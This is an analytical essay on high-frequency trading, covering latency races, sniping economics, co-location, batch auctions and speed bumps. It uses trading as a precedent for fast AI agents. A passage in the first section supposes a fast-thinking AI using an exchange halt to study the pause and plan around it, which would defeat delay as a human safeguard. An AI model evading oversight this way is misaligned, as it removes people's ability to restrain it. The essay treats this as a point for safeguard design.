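# High-Frequency Trading as a Precedent for Fast AI Agents

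## How high-frequency trading works and what it means to be fast

High-frequency trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other assets by programs that place, change and cancel orders within fractions of a second and hold their positions only briefly. It developed on electronic exchanges in the 2000s and displaced most of the human dealers there. The institutions around it did not speed up to match. Investors still take days or weeks to change their minds about a company, and regulators can need months to work out what went wrong in one afternoon. High-frequency trading is the longest-studied case of software acting faster than people can follow, which makes it an obvious precedent for anyone setting safeguards for general AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals through many kinds of action rather than one fixed task. How much it can teach depends on what "fast" means,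 and trading firms and writers on AI have used the word in rather different ways.

### One order, from signal to trade

Most large exchanges run on an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use one. Anyone can post an offer in an order book, whereas in the older arrangement a handful of large dealers announced a price at which they would buy and a higher one at which they would sell, and everyone else could only accept or refuse those prices. The bid is the highest price that a waiting buyer will pay, the ask is the lowest that a waiting seller will accept, and the bid-ask spread is the gap between them.

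When several offers compete, the one with the best price trades first, and among offers at the same price, the earliest trades first. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes this price-time priority as the rule on most exchanges. Speed gets a trader an earlier place in the queue at a given price. Because prices move in fixed steps, a trader who arrives later can get ahead only by giving up a full step in price. An order also loses its place if its price or size is changed. *Market Making under a Weakly Consistent Limit Order Book Model* (2019) points out that a program that kept adjusting its offers to follow the market, as it would under a well-known theoretical model, would be at the back of every queue and hardly ever trade.

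Suppose the price of the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, rises in Chicago, where it trades electronically. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites evidence that the E-mini does more than any other US share-index product to set the level of the stock market, so its rise is news about nearly every large American share. The computers that match orders for those shares are in New Jersey. A program there receives the new Chicago price. Under its rule, Microsoft shares on offer at the old price are now cheap, so it sends an order to buy.

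*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives a real snapshot of the order book for Microsoft, in which the bid is $24.062 and the ask is $24.069, a spread of seven tenths of a cent. If an order then arrives to buy 2,000 shares at no more than $24.08, the exchange matches it with the cheapest seller, then the next cheapest, and each seller receives the price he posted, which may be lower than $24.08. Only 1,700 shares are for sale within the limit, so the other 300 stay in the book as an offer to buy at $24.08. This is now the best bid, and the best ask has risen to $24.09.

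Many of the sellers in such a trade will be market makers, traders who keep offers to buy and to sell open and earn the difference between the two prices. Here they lost because the news from Chicago had made their offers stale and their cancellations did not reach the exchange before the buyer's order. A market maker therefore needs speed to withdraw a stale offer before someone takes it. This is a large part of why market makers cancel so many orders, a habit that outsiders find suspicious. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, wrote in 2010 that market-making programs may cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second.

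Kirilenko and colleagues looked for the buyer's side of this race in E-mini trades from 3 to 5 May 2010. When the fastest accounts were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty. These accounts also bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts offered at a price just before it rose. These patterns are consistent with fast traders picking off stale offers, but also with fast traders being good at forecasting the next few seconds.

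Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. In an example from Gould and colleagues, buyers are waiting for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48, and the best ask is $1.53. Someone who sells four lots at once, and will accept as little as $1.47, sells two at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48, and the spread widens from three cents to five. A seller who refuses anything below $1.50 sells only two lots, but the other two stay in the order book as the new best ask, and the spread narrows to one cent. *Equity market data for quarter ending June 2026*, from the Australian markets regulator ASIC, gives an average spread of 0.11% for the 200 largest securities, with about A$718,000 in orders at the best prices.

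### What counts as high-frequency trading

Nobody has settled this. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) lists five traits that people often attribute to the firms involved:

- very fast programs for generating and sending orders;
- co-location (renting space for computers beside the exchange's own) and direct data feeds;
- positions that open and close within a very short time;
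- many orders that the firm cancels soon after sending them;
- an end to the day with close to nothing in hand.

Four years later, the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) still found no precise legal definition of the term. *High-Frequency Trading and Systemic Risk* (Sánchez Serrano, 2021) found no common definition worldwide, and noted that the existing definitions give no figure for "high speed".

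Because the term is vague, estimates of high-frequency trading's market share depend on the definition used. ESMA, the European markets regulator, measured the same trades in two ways, using a sample of 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013 (described in CMS's *ESMA*, 2014). Firms known for high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded. The share rose to 43% when ESMA went stock by stock and counted any firm that behaved in a high-frequency manner, including investment banks. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* gives the corresponding shares of orders as 58% and 76%.

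Kirilenko and colleagues used trading data to classify over 15,000 accounts in the E-mini. They selected those that bought and sold all day while holding little, and labelled the 16 most active of them high-frequency traders. On an average day, 15 of these accounts traded, making up 34% of all volume, while the 189 slower accounts of the same type made up about 10%. About half of the fast accounts' volume came from taking offers that others had posted, so high-frequency trading is not the same as market making. In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp instead classify traders by reaction time, which is perhaps closest to what "fast" suggests.

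High-frequency traders place and cancel orders extremely fast, but they can hold the resulting positions for much longer. The Australian regulator found in early 2015 that they held their share positions for 52 minutes on average, according to Investor Daily's *ASIC reports on HFT and dark liquidity*.

### From the trading floor to a trillion messages

Nasdaq had automated its trading by the 1990s, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) relied mainly on people on a trading floor until October 2006. It changed partly because of regulation. Older rules had protected the floor's prices by stopping other markets from trading at worse ones, even when trading at the floor's price took many seconds. In 2005 the SEC dropped that protection for prices that humans handled manually.

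In January 2005, the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order that could trade immediately. By October 2009, it took 0.7 seconds. Its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25% as rival electronic venues took the business. The number of daily trades in those stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. Many exchanges also began paying a small rebate to whoever had posted the waiting offer in a trade. The SEC credited the combination of automation and rebates with creating a new business, in which firms with fast computers and no formal duty to the market do what the floor's specialists used to do.

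In 2010 the SEC cited estimates that typically put high-frequency trading at half of US share volume or more. *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O'Connor, 2025), written for the broker Liquidnet, puts the share close to 45%, counting high-frequency firms together with market makers that are not banks. The apparent decline means little because the figure depends heavily on how high-frequency trading is defined. Overall US share trading averaged a record $1.03 trillion a day in January 2026, about 50% more than a year before, according to Bloomberg's *US Stock Turnover Tops $1 Trillion a Day Amid Trading Surge* (2026).

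Message traffic has grown too. ICE, which owns the NYSE, reported that its NYSE systems processed over a trillion messages on each of two days in 2025, and *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reported a third such day in November 2026. The NYSE's president, Lynn Martin, put the peak at 1.2 trillion messages, in April 2025. At one message per second, a person would need about 38,000 years to review that day's traffic. Martin told Fortune (2025) that the exchange now relies on AI to monitor the messages because people cannot.

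### A ladder of time scales

The shortest reaction times in high-frequency trading are measured in hardware tests. STAC, an organisation that benchmarks trading technology, times a system from the last bit of incoming data it needs to make a decision to the first bit of the simulated order it sends. Exegy (2024) announced in June 2024 that it and the chip maker AMD had set a record of 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light travels about four metres in that time.

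A live exchange is slower, because the data has to reach the trader's machine and the order has to come back. At the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, the fastest reaction between the exchange's outgoing and incoming measuring points is 2,787 nanoseconds, or 2.8 microseconds, according to Digital AI Finance's *Chapter 8*. The full loop through an exchange still takes microseconds. The finance professor Gbenga Ibikunle writes in International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) that trading "often within nanoseconds" is now the norm, which describes the chips well enough but not the full loop.

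Distance adds far more delay than computing does. The Chicago futures exchange's computers are nearly 1,200 kilometres from those of the New Jersey stock exchanges. Light travelling in a straight line covers that distance in about 4 milliseconds. Microwave signals travel at within about 1% of the speed of light in a vacuum. Signals in glass fibre are over 30% slower, so they would take close to 6 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable.

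A person waiting for a light to come on takes about a fifth of a second to press a button in response, even though the task requires no judgement.

General AI agents come next, with steps that take longer than a human reflex. An agent of late 2026 typically chooses each step by running a large language model, which writes out its reasoning and then its action in tokens, or small pieces of text. Speeds differ considerably between models, but at an assumed 100 tokens a second, a 200-token step takes two seconds and a step with 3,000 tokens of reasoning takes half a minute, plus the time any tool needs to run.

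Human review is even slower. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs eight minutes just to read a 2,000-word log of what an agent did. An official investigation can take months. The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted 36 minutes, and US regulators published their joint report on it 147 days later, on 30 September.

| Event | Outside time | Fastest exchange reactions (2.8 µs) that would fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
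| Trading hardware on a test bench | 13.9 nanoseconds | less than one | STAC benchmark |
| Fastest reaction at Deutsche Börse | 2.8 microseconds | 1 | Digital AI Finance |
| Signal from Chicago to New Jersey | about 4 milliseconds | 1,400 | distance and the speed of light |
| Human reflex | about 0.2 seconds | 70,000 | usual laboratory range |
| One step by a general AI agent | 2 to 30 seconds | 700,000 to 11 million | assumed 100 tokens a second |
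| Human reading of a short log | 8 minutes | 170 million | assumed 250 words a minute |
| Official investigation | 147 days | 4.6 trillion | dates of the 2010 crash and report |

### Two kinds of speed

The lower rungs all measure reaction speed, the time between an event and the response, as measured from outside. A mousetrap reacts very quickly for the same reason a trading program does, because someone did the thinking beforehand and nothing is left to decide when the event comes. Traders reached microsecond reaction times largely by removing the need to think at the moment of action.

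The fastest trades leave time for very little computation. A chip whose clock ticks a billion times a second gets about fourteen ticks in 13.9 nanoseconds, enough to compare a few numbers and release an order prepared in advance. A program can do more in a microsecond or two. A reply under the Nvidia forum post *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* cites an audited result from April 2026 in which a small neural network answered in under two microseconds in 99% of runs. Ibikunle argues in International Banker that the ability of the underlying AI models to reason ultimately drives low-latency trading. That may be true of strategies that process news or satellite data over a sizeable fraction of a second, but it is hard to reconcile with the very fastest trades, which leave no time for anything one would ordinarily call reasoning.

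Writers on fast minds are concerned instead with thinking speed, the amount of thought a system completes per unit of outside time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, only much faster. His example is an emulated human brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Such a mind would have 40 seconds' worth of thought in the 4 milliseconds a signal takes to travel from Chicago to New Jersey, whereas a trading program would follow the same rule throughout.

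The trading record is useful evidence about programs that react long before any person could step in, and so need restraints already in place. It offers very little evidence about systems that use the interval to think. Suppose an exchange halts trading for five seconds. The programs wait, and their owners get a moment to look at what is happening. For Bostrom's emulated brain, five seconds would be nearly fourteen hours, long enough to study the halt and plan around it. Delay works as a safeguard only if people can use the time better than the system they are trying to restrain, which nobody has had to worry about in markets.

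Current AI agents react slowly but think quickly, at least as measured by text output. An agent that takes seconds over each step will lose any race decided by microseconds, but a hundred tokens a second is some 4,500 words a minute, around a hundred times the pace of a competent typist. An agent that can write software does not have to react in microseconds itself. Like the engineers at trading firms, it can take its time over a rule, build the rule into a small, fast program and leave that program to act. Experience from the exchanges applies almost directly to the program, but much less to the agent, which could read the results and write a better program before a human reviewer had finished reading the first log.

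## Predicting where fast agents will compete on speed

Trading firms spend heavily on speed only where arriving a few microseconds before a rival decides who gets the money. If the conditions that produce these races also occur outside financial markets, anyone who runs a shop, booking system or marketplace that AI agents use can predict whether the agents will compete on speed there.

### Shorter wires, faster signals

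The simplest way to save time is to move closer to the exchange. In co-location, an exchange rents out racks (cabinets that hold computers) in or beside the data centre where its own matching computers run. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 metres in a microsecond, so a firm ten kilometres away learns of each price change some 50 microseconds after a tenant does, and its order takes another 50 to get back. Even inside the building, a rack 20 metres closer to the matching computers would give its tenant a head start of a tenth of a microsecond, about seven times as long as the fastest trading hardware takes to respond on a test bench. Tenants would compete for that rack, so exchanges such as the NYSE give every tenant the same length of cable and coil up the slack.

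Equal cables don't equalize access to signals that start elsewhere, and much of the news that moves American shares starts in Chicago. The older fibre routes to New York followed railway lines and went around mountains, so a message took about 16 milliseconds to make the round trip. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a new, nearly straight cable that cut this to about 13 milliseconds. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, uses the cable's $300 million cost to show how much firms will invest.

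Within a couple of years, chains of microwave towers made the cable obsolete for this purpose. They cut the round trip to about 10 milliseconds and then to just over 8. Light in a straight line takes 7.9, so there is almost nothing left to save on this route. Together, the new cable and towers cut about 3 milliseconds from the one-way trip. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, who followed the change through trading data, estimated in 2014 that building them and running them for five years would cost more than $500 million.

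After that, the delay that firms could still reduce was mostly in their own machines. A well-written program on an ordinary server needs a few microseconds to turn an incoming price into an order. Firms moved their simplest rules onto custom-configured chips that can do it in well under one microsecond. This saves around a thousandth as much time as the towers did. Firms rarely publish what they spend on this, and hardware may be the smaller part of the cost. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) lists cables, chips, rooftops near exchanges and satellite links among the things firms buy for speed, and suggests that skilled people are the most important.

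### What a stale offer costs

All this spending makes sense once one looks at what happens to a single offer when news arrives.

Suppose a share is worth 100.00, and a market maker offers to sell one share at 100.02 and to buy one at 99.98. Public news then lifts the value to 100.05. Six firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same moment and react equally fast. The market maker sends a cancellation, while the other five send orders to buy at 100.02, since whoever gets the share at that price makes 0.03. Trading against an outdated quote in this way is called stale-quote sniping, or latency arbitrage.

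An exchange processes messages for a given share one at a time, so one of the six goes first even if they all arrive together. Among N equally fast firms, the market maker loses the race with probability (N−1)/N, which is 1/2 against one rival and 5/6 against five. Its expected loss here is 5/6 of 0.03, or 0.025. Older theories of market making attributed such losses to traders with private information. Here everyone has the same information, and the loss comes from the exchange processing messages one at a time.

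The market maker has to earn the money back from ordinary investors, who pay 0.02 above the share's value when they buy and receive 0.02 below it when they sell. Suppose there are two pieces of news of this size, up or down, for every three investor trades. The market maker takes in 0.06 from the investors and expects to lose 0.05 to snipers, which leaves 0.01. Each sniper expects to win one race in six and earns 0.03 from a win, so it also makes 0.01 on average from the two races. Because market making and sniping are equally profitable, no firm has a reason to switch, and the spread stays the same. If news came twice as often, the market maker would lose money at these prices. It would have to charge investors almost 0.03 per trade to make the two activities equally profitable again.

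This is a simplified version of the model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015). It leaves out every cost of making a market except sniping, so without sniping the spread would fall to zero. In a real market the spread would only narrow, because the other costs would remain.

In the same example, every firm has a reason to buy speed. If one of the five snipers pays for a slightly faster link, it wins both races, and its income rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The other snipers earn nothing until they buy the link too. Once all six firms have it, each is back to winning one race in six and earning 0.01, minus the price of the link. A firm that gave up the link alone would save that price but lose the 0.01. If the link costs each firm 0.01 over the same period, the firms together spend 0.06 on it, which is everything the investors paid. In the full model, firms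 keep joining the race until their total spending on speed roughly equals what investors pay.

Competition did not shrink the prize as firms got faster in a trade that Budish and colleagues studied. The trade was between the E-mini in Chicago and SPY, a fund traded in New York that tracks the same share index. The two prices should move together, so when one jumps first, a firm can briefly profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Over those years, the median profit per unit traded hardly changed, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with market turbulence. Firms therefore had to be more than ten times as fast to win the same prize. Aquilina and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

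### Counting the races in London

One pair of assets may be unusual, and ordinary market data are a poor guide to the rest. An order to snipe that arrives too late doesn't change the order book, so the data show only the winner of a race, which makes it hard to tell that there was a race.

Aquilina and colleagues got around this by using the London Stock Exchange's message logs, which Britain's financial regulator obtained through its legal powers. The logs cover all the shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They include the exchange's replies to firms whose orders or cancellations arrived too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

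The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's systems let the winner's message overtake it. Races accounted for about 22% of the value traded in these shares.

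The average race was worth about £2, and a race at the 90th percentile was worth £7. About a fifth of races lost money for the winner, judging by the price one second later. The profits add up only because there are so many races. They came to 0.53 hundredths of a percent of all trading outside races, or about 53p on a £10,000 trade. The whole cost of trading at the quoted prices was only a little over three hundredths of a percent, or just over £3 on the same trade. The researchers conclude that a market design that eliminated these races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors.

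Six firms had 82% of the wins in races and 87% of the losses. Of the offers taken in races, they took about 80% but had posted only 42%, which means much of the money flowed to them from slower firms. Slower firms can keep posting offers because sniping widens the spread just enough to cover their losses, at investors' expense. In the worked example, a slow market maker would be sniped every time and lose 0.06 on the two pieces of news, but it would take in 0.06 from investors and break even.

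Aquilina and colleagues put the yearly stakes at about £60 million for the UK and $5 billion for share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with quite different rules, and the data are now eleven years old. The 17% figure also depends on the assumption that market makers would pass the whole saving on to investors. Budish co-wrote both papers and advocates the remedy they favour, which is to match orders in batches. None of this casts much doubt on the count of races, which comes straight from the exchange's records, but I would not be surprised by a worldwide total well outside the range.

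### Rain on the towers, and the case for fast trading

Economists with no stake in that remedy have found evidence that supports the London result. Heavy rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York, so during storms the firms with the fastest links have to fall back on fibre, which their rivals also have. Rain over Ohio doesn't affect what most shares are worth, so each storm is a natural experiment in removing the fastest firms' advantage. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) compared trading during these storms with trading at other times. While the links were down, market makers lost less to better-timed traders, and trading became cheaper for everyone else. The same thing happened when the speed gap closed permanently. Because firms still compete on speed over fibre during a storm, the experiment is better evidence about the harm from unequal speed than about a race between equals.

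Defenders of fast trading also have good evidence. In 2003 the NYSE began using software instead of clerks to update its best prices, starting with some shares before others. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used the staggered dates to isolate the effect of automated trading, and found that it narrowed spreads, most clearly in large companies' shares. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) studied price discovery, or how new information gets into prices. In Nasdaq data, high-frequency traders tended to buy before lasting rises and sell before lasting falls, and to trade against temporary pricing errors. Some evidence even favours co-location. Brogaard and other colleagues found in 2015 that when the Stockholm exchange sold a faster co-location service, the buyers were mainly market makers, who used it to protect their offers, and spreads narrowed.

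These findings conflict with the London ones less than they seem to. The NYSE study compares software with clerks, while the London study compares software with software that is a few microseconds faster. Automation can have made trading much cheaper even while the race for speed keeps costs from falling further. Aquilina and colleagues say that the electronic era has brought clear improvements on the whole. They also note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, which would mean that investors had most of the benefit before firms built microwave links to New York.

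Something similar applies to price discovery. The winner of a race moves the price to its new level, and a study of who moves prices will credit the winner. But if the winner had not traded, the next firm to arrive would usually have moved the price 5 or 10 microseconds later, a delay that probably no investor would have noticed.

The Stockholm result is harder to dismiss. It suggests that speed helps investors when market makers buy it to avoid snipers, but harms investors when snipers buy it. But an exchange sells the same server rack space to both groups.

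### China moves the servers out

Reuters' *China curbs ‘flash boys’ access to exchange data, sources say* (2026) reported in January that China's securities regulator had asked brokers to remove servers dedicated to individual clients from exchange data centres. Futures exchanges had the earliest deadlines. The Shanghai Futures Exchange gave high-speed clients until the end of February and everyone else until 30 April, according to Asia Times (2026), citing Bloomberg.

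The stock exchanges came next. The most detailed account is *独家｜上交所行动之后深交所也将切换交易线路，周边机房已“供应紧张”* by Fang, Zhou and Liang (2026), reporters at the business outlet Yicai, who relied on brokers and a document they had obtained. In a March notice, the Shanghai Stock Exchange told brokers to stop using local lines inside the building for orders by the end of June and for market data by the end of July. Shanghai completed the switch on 31 July. Brokers expected Shenzhen to follow on 7 August. They also expected to have their racks out of the Shanghai building by the end of September and out of Shenzhen's by early October.

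The new rules also require messages to take at least two milliseconds for a round trip on the wide-area lines that replace the local ones. In Yang's *交易所接入规范落地，券商服务器柜台迎调整，量化机构寻求机房解决方案* (2026), a fund manager says that Shanghai's market data already arrive two milliseconds later, even for firms that have not yet moved out. Tenants used to get the data within microseconds.

In two milliseconds, light can travel through 200 kilometres of fibre and back. If the exchange made everyone's delay equal, a firm anywhere in greater Shanghai would have no reason to care where its servers stood. Yet firms rushed to rent space near the exchange's data centre. Monthly rent for a standard rack there rose from about 7,000 yuan to 10,000 yuan ($1,480), according to a leasing insider cited in *Server Rack Rents Near Shanghai Stock Exchange Surge* (Zhou, Fang and Liang, 2026). Part of the rise must reflect hundreds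 of displaced machines needing space at once. But an official at one fund said it rented there because a shorter distance means faster data.

That is a sensible choice if the two milliseconds are only a minimum. A firm whose line takes 2.000 milliseconds still beats one whose line takes 2.005, and five microseconds was enough to win a typical race in London. Cailian Press's *交易所关停局域网行情通道后，市场最关注这六个变化带来的影响* (2026) similarly argues that richer firms can still pay for premium lines, better routing and sites close to the exchange, though these won't bring delays back down to their old level. Firms still have a reason to compete on speed because the order of arrival still decides who trades.

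The effect on investors is not yet known. Turnover in the two markets dipped to 2.01 trillion yuan on the first trading day after Shanghai's switch and was above 2.2 trillion the next day, but turnover doesn't measure spreads. Someone at a quantitative fund told Yang that only a few ultra-fast strategies really depend on this kind of speed, and an industry insider told Zhou and colleagues that the traders hit hardest trade fairly modest volumes.

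### A test for AI agents

The worked example contains very little that is specific to finance. AI agents should be expected to race wherever three conditions hold together:

- several agents can see the same signal at nearly the same time;
- whoever acts first takes the prize, and the rest get little or nothing;
- the system settles close calls by time of arrival.

If any of these conditions is missing, speed matters less. An agent can usually wait if no other agent knows what it knows. If there is plenty for everybody, as when a thousand agents order printer paper, being second is no disadvantage. And if a seller draws lots among everyone who applies within the hour, applying sooner doesn't improve an agent's chances, though applying again under another name may improve them a great deal.

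Concert ticket sales easily meet the test. The seller announces the opening time to everyone, each seat goes to one buyer, and on a first-come, first-served site the earliest completed request gets it. This is why scalpers have used automated buying programs for years. A general AI agent is too slow to beat such a program by clicking through the site itself, but it can write its own buying program the day before the sale.

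The trading record also suggests how hard agents will compete. How much a firm will spend depends on the size of the prize and how often it comes up, and the E-mini trade was as profitable per unit at 7 milliseconds as it had been at 97. If a $100 ticket resells for $250, the prize is $150 whether the winning program needs a second or a millisecond. Making the site faster or blocking the slowest bots does not change that. A market maker can widen its spread in response to fast traders, but a band that wants its fans to have cheap seats will not raise the price to $250, so the prize remains and ordinary fans lose tickets to bots.

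A site's owner can check the logs to see whether agents are already competing on speed. "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" used failed messages to identify races on the London Stock Exchange, and a ticket site's logs can similarly show failed requests. If many requests for the same seat arrive within a few milliseconds and only one succeeds, that is a race. If the gap between the winner and the first loser shrinks from one sale to the next, the buyers are investing in speed.

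Security updates fit the comparison less neatly. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the new code with the old, work out what the flaw was and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the update. An unpatched machine is like a stale offer that its owner is trying to cancel before someone else takes it. But several attackers can break into the same machine, so they need to beat the owner more than each other, and there is no queue in which a microsecond could matter. The contest runs over hours or days, most of which are spent understanding the flaw and testing the fix, so the advantage goes to agents that think quickly rather than those that only react quickly. An organisation that installs updates once a month is like a slow market maker that loses every race, but it cannot recover its losses by charging investors.

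## Taking away the reward for being first

The owner of an exchange or a website who finds a race there can police it, by deciding who may race, or change the rule that causes it. The European trading venue Aquis polices racing by barring firms that trade for their own profit from taking other people's offers. The US Congress chose policing for ticket sales in 2016, when it banned programs that get around a seller's purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases a little over four years later. Enforcement is slow partly because racers are hard to tell from everyone else. In share trading, the same firm can make markets one second and snipe stale offers the next, using the same machines. Changing the rule so that arriving first brings no reward removes the need to work out who is racing.

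### Batch auctions

The best-known proposal of this kind is the frequent batch auction. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, a tenth of a second each in the version that Budish and colleagues suggest, and repeats three steps in every interval:

1. It collects orders and cancellations without showing them to other traders.
2. When the interval ends, it finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and everyone who trades gets that price.
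3. It publishes the result, and unfilled orders wait for the next auction unless their owners withdraw them.

In an example from *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021), buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and 50 at 9.99, while sellers offer 50 at 10.00 and 50 at 10.01. Twenty shares trade at 10.00, and 30 remain for sale at that price. The exchange has to divide the 20 sales among the sellers who asked for 10.00. The design that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes divides them in proportion to order size, so a seller who arrived a microsecond earlier gets nothing extra.

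Suppose that auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, and that one trader reacts to news instantly while a rival takes 0.1 milliseconds. If the news comes in the first 99.9 milliseconds of an interval, both traders get their messages in before the auction and the exchange treats them alike. If it comes in the last 0.1 milliseconds, only the faster trader's message arrives in time. The advantage therefore matters for about one piece of news in a thousand, whereas in continuous trading it matters every time. The typical winning margin in London was 5 to 10 microseconds, which would matter at most once in ten thousand.

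Traders then have to compete on price. In the earlier example, the market maker's offer to sell at 100.02 goes stale when the share's value rises to 100.05. The market maker will nearly always cancel the offer in time. If it doesn't, the five snipers' orders all enter the same auction, where the highest bid wins. The snipers outbid each other until the price reaches about 100.05, where no profit is left, so the market maker receives roughly what the share is worth. Even in the last 0.1 milliseconds, a fast sniper makes money only if no equally fast rival bids against it. A faster link is therefore worth very little to anyone in this market, and the market maker no longer has to charge investors for its losses to snipers.

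### Taiwan switches to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions like these every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. It was the last large exchange to use them as its main way of matching orders. According to Taipei Times (2020), the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and give traders more information before they traded.

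Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones, whose trading rules did not change. Their main test covers the three months before and three months after the switch, leaving out February to April, when the pandemic hit both markets hardest. The costs below combine a purchase and a later sale, and are in hundredths of a percent of the value traded.

| Cost | Auctions | Continuous trading | Change, adjusted using Korean shares |
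|---|---|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to better-timed traders | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Total cost to the trader | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

The simple theory of sniping predicts the result in the first row but leaves out the drawback of batching shown in the second. Market makers may be able to manage their holdings more cheaply when they can trade at any moment, but the data cannot distinguish this effect from that of lower profits. In the least traded third of the shares, the two effects cancelled out. Prices became more accurate on some measures and less accurate on others.

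Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-frequency traders, studied the same switch in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) and instead found narrower spreads and more stable prices under continuous trading, according to The TRADE. The pandemic adjustment alone does not explain the conflict, since Indriawan and colleagues found wider spreads even in the raw Taiwanese figures. Measurement may explain part of it, because an auction has no standing bid and ask in the usual sense, and Indriawan and colleagues had to use the prices of unfilled orders instead. Their result is not settled, since it is a 5% difference measured across a pandemic, but it deserves more weight than Citadel's because it includes a Korean comparison and Citadel has a commercial interest in continuous trading.

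It also comes from five-second auctions. Auctions every tenth of a second would make market makers wait far less and would still remove nearly all of the advantage of being 0.1 milliseconds faster.

### IEX and the coil of fibre

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to orders. At IEX, a US exchange, every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre that adds 350 microseconds. Cancellations go through the coil too, so the delay alone does not change who wins a race. A sniper's order that enters the coil five microseconds before the market maker's cancellation also leaves it five microseconds before.

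The protection works because IEX's own software receives prices from other exchanges without going through the coil. When the software calculates that a price is about to move, it reprices or cancels stale offers whose owners have chosen this protection. Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, notes that data take between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. Even if a sniper's order reached the coil instantly, it would come out 350 microseconds later, after the news had reached IEX.

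IEX showed in an earlier court case that 24% of the trading on its share exchange happened during the 0.007% of the day when its software detected an unstable price. That is less than two seconds in a six-and-a-half-hour session. Ordinary investors are very unlikely to have traded so heavily in those moments by chance.

The case Rosenbaum decided was about options, contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. US exchanges list about 1.5 million of them, and a single change in a share's price can make hundreds of offers stale at once. In September 2025 the SEC approved IEX's plan for an options exchange with the same kind of coil and repricing. Citadel, which accounts for about 30% of US trading in share options, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Citadel's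 lawyer told the judges the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants".

Citadel's argument has some force. The software acts when a stale price would cost the market maker money, but not when the stale price favours the market maker. Brokers cannot easily avoid the exchange, because US rules generally oblige them to trade at the best displayed price, wherever it is.

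The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. It held that the law forbids only unfair discrimination, and that market makers take on a risk that others don't, because they must keep offers open on many options. It accepted the SEC's prediction that other investors would benefit through better prices. It also noted that the repricing follows a published formula, which IEX cannot change without filing a new rule with the SEC. The formula would affect offers for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, and for up to 0.2%, or about 47 seconds, for some options.

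The judges were deciding whether the SEC had been reasonable, which is much easier to show than that the design helps investors. Much of the evidence of harm came from market makers who stood to gain. IEX's options exchange opened on 2 October, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, so evidence on its prices will take a while to gather.

### Delaying only those who take an offer

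Some exchanges have tried the blunter method of delaying orders that would take an existing offer but not delaying cancellations, which gives market makers a head start in every race.

Cboe, a US exchange operator, proposed a delay of up to four milliseconds for its EDGA share exchange in 2019. A market maker could have withdrawn its offer during the delay, but a buyer could not have withdrawn an order, because EDGA would have held the cancellation until the order came out of the delay. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump* lists the fund manager BlackRock and groups representing mutual funds among the opponents, so the opposition extended beyond fast traders. The SEC rejected the plan in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020). One reason, as CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road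 Block* (2020) reported, was that Cboe had not justified the four-millisecond length. IEX can justify its 350-microsecond delay by the distances between buildings.

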